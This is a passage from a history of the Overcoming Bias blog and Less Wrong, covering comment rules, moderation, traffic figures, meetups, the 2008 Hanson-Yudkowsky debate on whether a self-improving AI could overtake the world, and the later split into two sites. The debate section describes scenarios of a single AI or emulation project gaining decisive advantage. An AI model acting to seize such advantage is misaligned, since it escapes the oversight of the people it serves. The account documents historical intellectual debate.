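Readers noticed the change. In January 2007 one reader had quoted the formula "Overcoming Bias = Robin Hanson" to disagree with it. The reader was just as impressed by the other contributors, and thought the blog would lose little momentum if Hanson posted less often but still regularly. The blogger nameandnature thought the site was FHI's, but wrote almost entirely about Yudkowsky when recommending it in October 2008. Another reader later remembered it as basically Yudkowsky's blog, with Hanson's posts as the entertainment during the intermission.

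### Rules for comments

In the first 50 days people left 1,392 comments, about 14 per post. Hanson assured readers in January 2007 that no conversation ever expires, but several doubted it. One wrote that comments on an old post reach hardly anyone except the person who runs the site, and supposed that he would have to become a contributor to revive an old discussion. Another thought the recent comments list kept discussions going on the best blogs, provided it covered about a week.

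Overcoming Bias had such a list in its sidebar, but it showed only the latest ten comments. With over 12,000 comments in the first year, the whole list would have turned over about every seven hours. One busy commenter could push everyone else off it, so the editors made a rule against this. The post *2 of 10, not 3 total* corrected a rumour that people could comment only three times in a thread. The actual rule was that a person should usually have no more than two of the ten recent comments, rarely three and never four, so that nobody dominated the discussion. Someone on LessWrong objected that the rule was hard on people in unusual time zones, whose comments stay on the list while everyone else sleeps, and suggested an hourly limit instead.

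This rule dates from the group years, because the post first appeared on Overcoming Bias. The open threads for general discussion also date from then, and commenters on Yudkowsky's hundredth post mention one. Other rules are harder to date. Under the rules on the Overcoming Bias About page, which is from 2013 or later, commenters should stay under 500 words except in the monthly open threads, quote sparingly and use only one name. According to the page, the one-name rule helps enforce the limit of two in ten, so the editors may have introduced both together. There is no similar evidence for when the word limit began.

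The page also warns that the editors may remove spam and "trollers" and ban people. After the move to Less Wrong, Yudkowsky made the general case for such moderation there in *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*. He argued that good online communities die mainly because they refuse to defend themselves. In his view, a fool lowers the level of discussion a little, or more if he is prolific. The worst case is a fool just articulate enough that the regulars feel obliged to correct him, because he then dominates the conversation.

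Less Wrong users later disagreed about how strictly Yudkowsky had moderated. One wrote that he had always run something like a reign of terror. Another found this puzzling and pointed to the harshly critical comments that remain under his posts from 2007 to 2009. Those comments show that he tolerated a good deal of criticism, but not how much he deleted, since later readers cannot see deleted comments.

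Some people left by choice. In August 2007 a commenter called Matthew C wrote on Econlib that he had given up on Overcoming Bias. He believed Hanson was sincere but had come to see the blog as an echo chamber in which some of the most prominent participants lacked any humility. One reader replied that Matthew C was leaving over a remark by a mere commenter, and another suspected he was unhappy because people had dismissed his case for psychic powers. The economist Barkley Rosser applauded Hanson's efforts but was closer to Matthew C's view. He called Yudkowsky "especially arrogant and biased", though clearly very smart.

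The blogger nameandnature saw the commenters as a remedy for this. The blogger wrote that Yudkowsky was self-taught and needed equally clever readers to tell him when he was covering old ground, had missed the standard arguments against his position or was using a term in an unusual sense.

### Traffic, Reddit and meetups

Some of the first readers came from economics blogs. In 2007 Kling introduced Hanson to his readers as someone they had already heard about from Cowen, Caplan and Kling himself. Three quarters of the early visitors were in the four main time zones of the United States and only 5% were in Britain's, so the Oxford connection does not seem to have attracted many British readers.

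Hanson published the visitor numbers for January and November 2007, and Yudkowsky published those for spring 2008. The ranks are from Technorati, a search engine for blogs.

| Date | Visits since launch | Comments since launch | Technorati rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | 33,410 | 1,392 | not given |
| November 2007 | half a million | over 12,000 | 7,946 |
| Spring 2008 | one million | not given | top 5,000 |

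Yudkowsky also reported that the blog was among the top ten economics blogs, although much of its content was about psychology and AI. He later said that it received around 250,000 pageviews a month while he was posting daily.

That estimate is plausible. He announced the millionth visit before a convention that began on 18 April 2008, so the second half million visits took at most 150 days, an average of at least 3,300 a day. In its first 50 days the blog received about 670 visits a day, and people looked at 2.3 pages per visit. If they still looked at that many in 2008, 3,300 visits a day would make about 230,000 pageviews a month. This assumes that Hanson and Yudkowsky counted visits in the same way. Neither gave a number of subscribers, and their readers could only guess. One reader spoke of a few hundred enthusiasts, and another used 5,000 regular readers as an example.

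Some of the traffic came in bursts from Reddit, a site where users vote links up or down. In late 2007 Yudkowsky's "When None Dare Urge Restraint", about the American reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001, reached first place there. A fan had submitted it under his own headline, which he thought would attract readers. He felt somewhat bad about the result, but Yudkowsky told him to carry on.

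But Yudkowsky was not sure how often this should happen. He thought political posts were less interesting and led to worse discussions. They also went against Hanson's advice to "tug the rope sideways", or push policy in directions that neither side is fighting over, and against his own principle that people should first learn rationality on problems that do not distract them. In favor of political posts, he told a story about a member of Congress who visited a gathering of transhumanists. The visitor asked how many had signed up for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, and many hands went up. Fewer went up when the visitor asked who could name their representative. "And you wonder why you don't have much political influence," the visitor said. Yudkowsky concluded that being a little relevant now and then had some value, and considered writing another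 political post.

To keep the new visitors, the editors also added a Welcome page. They displayed it prominently because moving it somewhere less conspicuous during the rush of visitors from Reddit had not led people to read more pages, though Yudkowsky admitted that this test consisted of eyeballing the numbers.

The most popular post was apparently *My Favorite Liar*, by a reader named Kai Chang. It describes an economics professor, Dr. K, who announced in his first class that each of his lectures would contain one lie for the students to catch. The lies were obvious at first but became subtler, and when nobody caught one, the students had to search their notes until the following week. After the most difficult lecture of the term, they spent almost ten minutes offering theories, and Dr. K rejected them all. He then told them that the lecture had contained no lie, and that the lie was his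 claim in the first class that every lecture would have one. He said he was glad they had gone over their notes so carefully, since much of the material would be in the final exam.

The post is much closer than most of Yudkowsky's series to what the editorial board had asked for. It has one clear point and a real-life example, and readers needed no background to enjoy it or pass it on. Berkun recommended it on his own blog in *Why Teachers Should Lie (to promote critical thinking)* and compared it with a 1995 essay by the critic Neil Postman, in which a teacher warns the class at the start of term that he is an imperfect scholar.

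Readers also began to meet in person. Yudkowsky had planned a first gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area for mid-January 2008, but it took place on 21 February at a Sichuan restaurant in Millbrae. According to *Classic Sichuan in Millbrae, Thu Feb 21, 7pm* (2008), 15 people said they would definitely come and 27 said maybe. Hanson was also due to attend. That November, Caplan joked on Econlib about meet-ups in cities around the world, which suggests that readers were meeting elsewhere too.

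By December the Bay Area group was meeting regularly. In *Bay Area Meetup Wed 12/10 @8pm*, Yudkowsky (2008) invited readers to a workshop in Menlo Park, where one member would present his ideas on defining intelligence and others could bring papers to pass around. He asked people to sign up for the group's announcements so that the organisers would not have to post every meeting on the main blog.

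## The AI debate and the split into two sites, 2008 to 2009

Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of November and December 2008 arguing on the blog about AI. They disagreed over whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world, which they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints 55 posts on the question: 27 by Hanson, 25 by Yudkowsky, two by Carl Shulman and one by the economist James Miller. Yudkowsky wrote at least one of his posts earlier, in June, as a "down payment" on an argument he did not yet have time to make.

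### Whether one AI could overtake the world

Yudkowsky started from optimization, which he described as the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. A car designer does this, because almost no other arrangement of the same parts would drive. Natural selection optimized human brains, and human brains now optimize technology, but their inventions barely change the brains. An AI that could rewrite its own code would improve its own ability to make improvements. Yudkowsky compared this to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly, but if the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. He thought an AI too weak to make useful changes to itself would make no progress, but one above that threshold would improve rapidly.

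Hanson started from economic history. He imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to make better tools and keeps them to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never dominated any industry. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also argued that innovations leak to others who can copy them. Humans left chimpanzees far behind because chimpanzees could not copy them, but the first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could. He expected the gains from AI to spread through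 the economy in the same way.

Yudkowsky was shocked that Hanson put Engelbart's mouse in the same category as a bigger prefrontal cortex. He argued that people can pick up a mouse and use it, but cannot borrow an improved way of thinking from an AI. Hanson asked why other AIs could not borrow it. This was a good question, because Yudkowsky's argument explained why humans might fall behind AIs, but not why one AI would leave all the others behind.

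The guest posts discussed a different technology, the computer copies of human brains that Hanson had once considered writing a book about. On 22 November, Hanson described a race among dozens of companies to build them. He could not see how the leader would be much more than a year ahead, or how it could "take over the world".

Shulman replied the same day with a small model in which a project has knowledge *s* and computing hardware *h*. Each unit of hardware can run *e* emulated researchers, and *e* depends on how much the project already knows. Knowledge grows at the rate *h* × *e*. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes the intervals a tenth as long. If *e* rises more slowly than *s*, each doubling takes longer than the last. Shulman argued that a steady pace would require a very particular relation between *e* and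 *s*. Once it was cheaper to run an emulated engineer than to hire a human one, a project with access to a large share of a country's computers could set off an explosion of improvement.

Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. A company that uses its emulations for its own research gives up the rent others would pay for them, so its research is no cheaper. Shulman answered that a company that sold the technology would lose sole control of the design, and that governments would probably seize the project before the company could sell anything. Hanson's objection is standard economics, but it depends on the company being able to rent out its emulations without giving away how to make them.

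Miller expected the first emulation to be very expensive, so everybody would see cheap ones coming years in advance, and governments would spend trillions to get them first. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer to go slowly to make sure the technology was safe, yet each would gain by hurrying whatever the other did. Hanson replied that there need not be a race to win. He had already said that Shulman's comments sounded to him like "crazy paranoid rants", and had asked whether any social scientist found them remotely plausible. Miller answered yes, and wrote that if ten people are stuck on an island with limited food, any one of them might do best by killing the rest.

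A year earlier, Hanson had found too little conversation on the blog. This time, three authors posted on the same day and argued under each other's posts until some time after midnight, when Hanson announced that he was going to bed. Yudkowsky published a new post on the 23rd. They all signed their replies, and readers could follow the argument and join in.

The speed also caused problems. When Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's position and asked whether he had got it right, Yudkowsky answered in a hurry and apologised twice in case his comment made no sense. The June post had come "way out of order", before he had explained the ideas it relied on. The debate did not settle the matter, and the two men argued about it again in person in 2011.

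### Asking the readers what to do

On 17 November, with the AI debate just under way, Yudkowsky asked readers about the blog's future in a post titled "Whither OB?". The date comes from Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community*. Hanson planned to cut back once the debate ended. Yudkowsky had not finished his own material, but he was far behind schedule and needed to move on.

The editors could look for about seven good authors to each write one post a week. They could open a community site where anyone could post and readers could vote, and move the best posts to a front page. Or they could close the blog and keep the archive online. Bostrom thought they should not carry on if the blog would only get slowly worse.

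Yudkowsky wanted to try launching an online community, although it felt premature to him. A reader had written "My Favorite Liar", the blog's most popular post, and Yudkowsky wondered what would happen if a tenth of the readers each contributed one story as good. Neither he nor Hanson had time to read every submission, so the readers would have to sort them. He suggested keeping Overcoming Bias open with fewer posts, inviting new authors, and starting a community site for shorter and lighter pieces. FHI and the Singularity Institute had both offered to pay for software if necessary. Earlier descriptions of Oxford's support had not mentioned money.

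The most common answer was that fewer posts would be fine. Many readers were already behind on the posts, and one would have stayed subscribed for a single post a month. Another reader, who had read the whole archive in two weeks, could not understand this.

Opinions on a community site were much more divided. A commenter called Roland wanted a place where people could ask basic questions, such as what a prior is, because questions in the comments got lost after the first page or two. An unofficial forum already existed, but few people used it. Others expected an open site to attract people who liked to think of themselves as rational but did not want to improve. One reader called the blog "the Robin and Eliezer show" and doubted it was worth rebuilding without them.

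Voting worried people most. They had seen what it did to Digg and Reddit, and one commenter imagined a believer whose friends all voted for his post about the temptations of Satan. Another reader gave a more favourable example, Hacker News, a site for programmers whose users had recently voted to ban election stories. The reader concluded that people should vote on rules and leave moderators to enforce them. Several others also preferred human moderators. Somebody suggested charging a fee to join, which troublemakers would lose if banned.

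The idea of seven weekly authors got little support. One reader proposed searching the web for suitable essays and asking their authors to write more. Another was tempted to take a weekly slot but decided not to commit.

Another suggestion was to reserve the home page for a few chosen authors, add a community blog, and occasionally move the best community post to the home page. Yudkowsky announced a similar plan two months later.

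### The plan for Less Wrong

"OB Status Update" appeared on 27 January 2009, according to Timelines, seven weeks after somebody registered the domain lesswrong.com. Yudkowsky planned to build a second site from Reddit's code, which had become free to use. Reddit's users mostly posted links, but users of the new site would also be able to write whole posts. Every post would appear on Less Wrong, where readers would vote it up or down. The chief editors would then promote the posts they approved of to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as Less Wrong's front page. Promoted posts would move there with all their comments, rather than stay on both sites, because Google penalised duplicates.

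The new software would also let readers vote on comments and see which comment each reply answered. At first, people might have to register before commenting. Yudkowsky hoped to change this soon because he thought anonymous comments helped attract newcomers. He expected the work to take another week or two.

In the comments, Hanson described the same plan more guardedly. He wrote that Yudkowsky was developing a new website and would "tentatively" use his position as an editor to promote some posts from it. Whether that continued would depend on the posts' quality and relevance. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the editors might separate the two sites again if readers did not write good posts.

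One reader thought this likely, because Overcoming Bias already accepted outside submissions and got few, and doubted that a new format would help. The reader argued that anyone prepared to write good posts regularly would have to become a serious blogger, and would then prefer their own blog. Others disliked the name Less Wrong because it seemed to imply that the posts would still be wrong.

The update also shows how the blog was moderated. Yudkowsky told Caledonian, a persistent critic, that he looked forward to voting his comments down instead of deleting them. None of another frequent critic's comments had been deleted from Yudkowsky's posts, but three had been deleted from Hanson's. Deletion was evidently normal on the blog, and Yudkowsky was not the only one who did it. Under the new system, readers would do some of the moderating by voting. Yudkowsky (2009) wrote in *About Less Wrong*,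 a page he later updated, that comments with a score of −3 or lower are hidden from most readers unless they change their settings.

### Two separate sites

The wait lasted a month instead of a week or two. Yudkowsky announced a test version of the new site on 26 February in the Overcoming Bias post *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story*. Readers could register and comment, but only administrators could post, and the site had none of the old posts yet. He added that he, Hanson and Bostrom had revised some of the plans. Yudkowsky (2009) announced in *Posting now enabled* on 5 March that other people could post once they had 20 points of "karma", which they earned when others voted for their comments.

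Sources give different dates for the start of Less Wrong because they count from different events. The Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, gives February 2009, when the test version opened. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective charity, gives early March, when readers could start posting.

By then the editors seem to have dropped the idea of a common front page. *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong*, the notice on Overcoming Bias, said that each site would list the other's five latest posts in its sidebar and that readers should not expect regular summaries beyond that. Editors still promoted posts, but to Less Wrong's own front page. They made this change when ordinary readers had only just been allowed to post, so they could not have learned much about the quality of readers' posts. Two people immediately asked why there had to be two sites, or how the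 editors would decide what belonged where.

Yudkowsky's old posts moved to Less Wrong as its first content, and their old addresses now redirect there. Hanson kept Overcoming Bias. According to the blog's About page, the split happened partly because the topics had drifted, and Overcoming Bias became his "wide-ranging personal blog". In an earlier version of that page, he wrote that Tyler Cowen had warned him from the start that a blog's lead authors define it better than its topic does, and that he had learned Cowen was right.

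Chris Masse, who had covered the launch in 2006, called the change a "purge". He pointed out that the four posts that the economist Justin Wolfers wrote in 2007 were still on Hanson's supposedly personal blog, while links to Yudkowsky's posts led elsewhere. He also named Freakonomics as a group blog that had kept to one topic and done well. In an answer that appears on Masse's page *Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that only Yudkowsky had asked for his posts to be moved. He said Yudkowsky had chosen to leave to build a community with "fancy comment karma software", and that the same programmers had also written the code for Hanson's new site.

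There is little sign of bad feeling between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson wrote two posts on Less Wrong in its first days and, like Yudkowsky, could give people permission to post there. Some Less Wrong users still suspected a quarrel, and one thought the software was an excuse for people who wanted to separate. The software alone does not explain the split, because Hanson could have used it too. The simplest explanation is that Yudkowsky wanted a community that could run without him, while Hanson wanted to go on blogging about whatever interested him.

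People did write for Less Wrong at first, despite the fear that nobody would. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander soon became a regular contributor. Around 2013 he started his own blog. A reader had predicted several years earlier that serious bloggers would prefer to have their own. Yudkowsky turned to writing fiction around the same time, and by 2015 activity on the site was a fraction of what it had been, according to the EA Forum.

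### What Yudkowsky wanted from his readers

Yudkowsky announced the end of his daily posts in "The End of Sequences", counting 21 months of them, from August 2007 through April 2009. He planned to write at most one post a week, let other editors take over promoting posts, take a short holiday and study mathematics before returning to his book. On his own website he gives the end date as May 2009 and places all the posts on Overcoming Bias, although he had published much of the final series on Less Wrong. April fits his count, since May would make 22 months. He may have given May because the slower schedule began then.

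Yudkowsky explained that he was easier to replace as a writer on rationality than in his other work, and admitted to "ulterior motives". He had bet the 21 months on readers acting on what they had learned. They might support one of several causes, such as cryonics, research on ageing or the charity evaluator GiveWell, and mention who had sent them. People who discovered rationality through those causes might read further and eventually do skilled work for the Singularity Institute. He said that he had of course counted only on the help that would reach his own cause, but that he had still served the others faithfully because being open to them was useful to his own.

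He also urged readers to start at once, however small the contribution. In his experience, people who gave money one year gave again the next, while those who planned to give the next year were still planning to a year later. One reader thanked him with a $30 donation to the institute. Another, in Chicago, offered unskilled help, hoping to do specialised work later. Someone considering summer interns for the Bay Area asked such people to get in touch.

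Yudkowsky thus gave his critics a standard to judge him by. Some years later, a participant in an online discussion of the institute said that Yudkowsky's work on the two sites had apparently not produced a single full-time safe AI researcher for the institute. The participant acknowledged that a few people were almost certainly doing more and better research on the subject because of the posts, and asked whether the institute had expected more.

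The reply seems to have come from Shulman, who by then worked there. He had noticed more and more talented mathematicians and computer scientists taking an interest, some of them doing doctorates in AI. The institute did not yet have much of a research team, and Yudkowsky was still busy with his book. Shulman was fairly confident that, with enough money, the institute could assemble a competent team from people he already knew. He was less sure it could attract the very best, and noted that the Manhattan Project had employed 21 past or future Nobel laureates.

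The lack of a team reasonably explains the missing researchers, but it also means that the posts came before the organisation was ready to benefit from them. Shulman did not say how many people he had noticed, and it is hard to know how many of them would have found the subject anyway. The posts clearly influenced Miller, who wrote in the same discussion that Yudkowsky's work played a large part in his own forthcoming book on advanced AI, and that he ended his game theory classes with material from the posts.

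Influence on donors is easier to document. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Holden Karnofsky, one of the evaluator's founders, wrote that everything he knew about the risks of AI came from reading Less Wrong and Overcoming Bias and from talking to Michael Vassar, president of the institute that employed Yudkowsky. He believed the risks and possible benefits were enormous and thought it a shame that many people laughed at the subject, but he did not consider the institute a good place to donate. In the comments he explained that he was not convinced that any project he had heard of for reducing such risks would do more for human survival than ordinary good works.

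In January 2012 Karnofsky wrote that he still stood by all of this. That spring he published a long critique of the institute on Less Wrong. Yudkowsky welcomed it as the second attempt at informed criticism of the institute, counting the debate with Hanson as the first.
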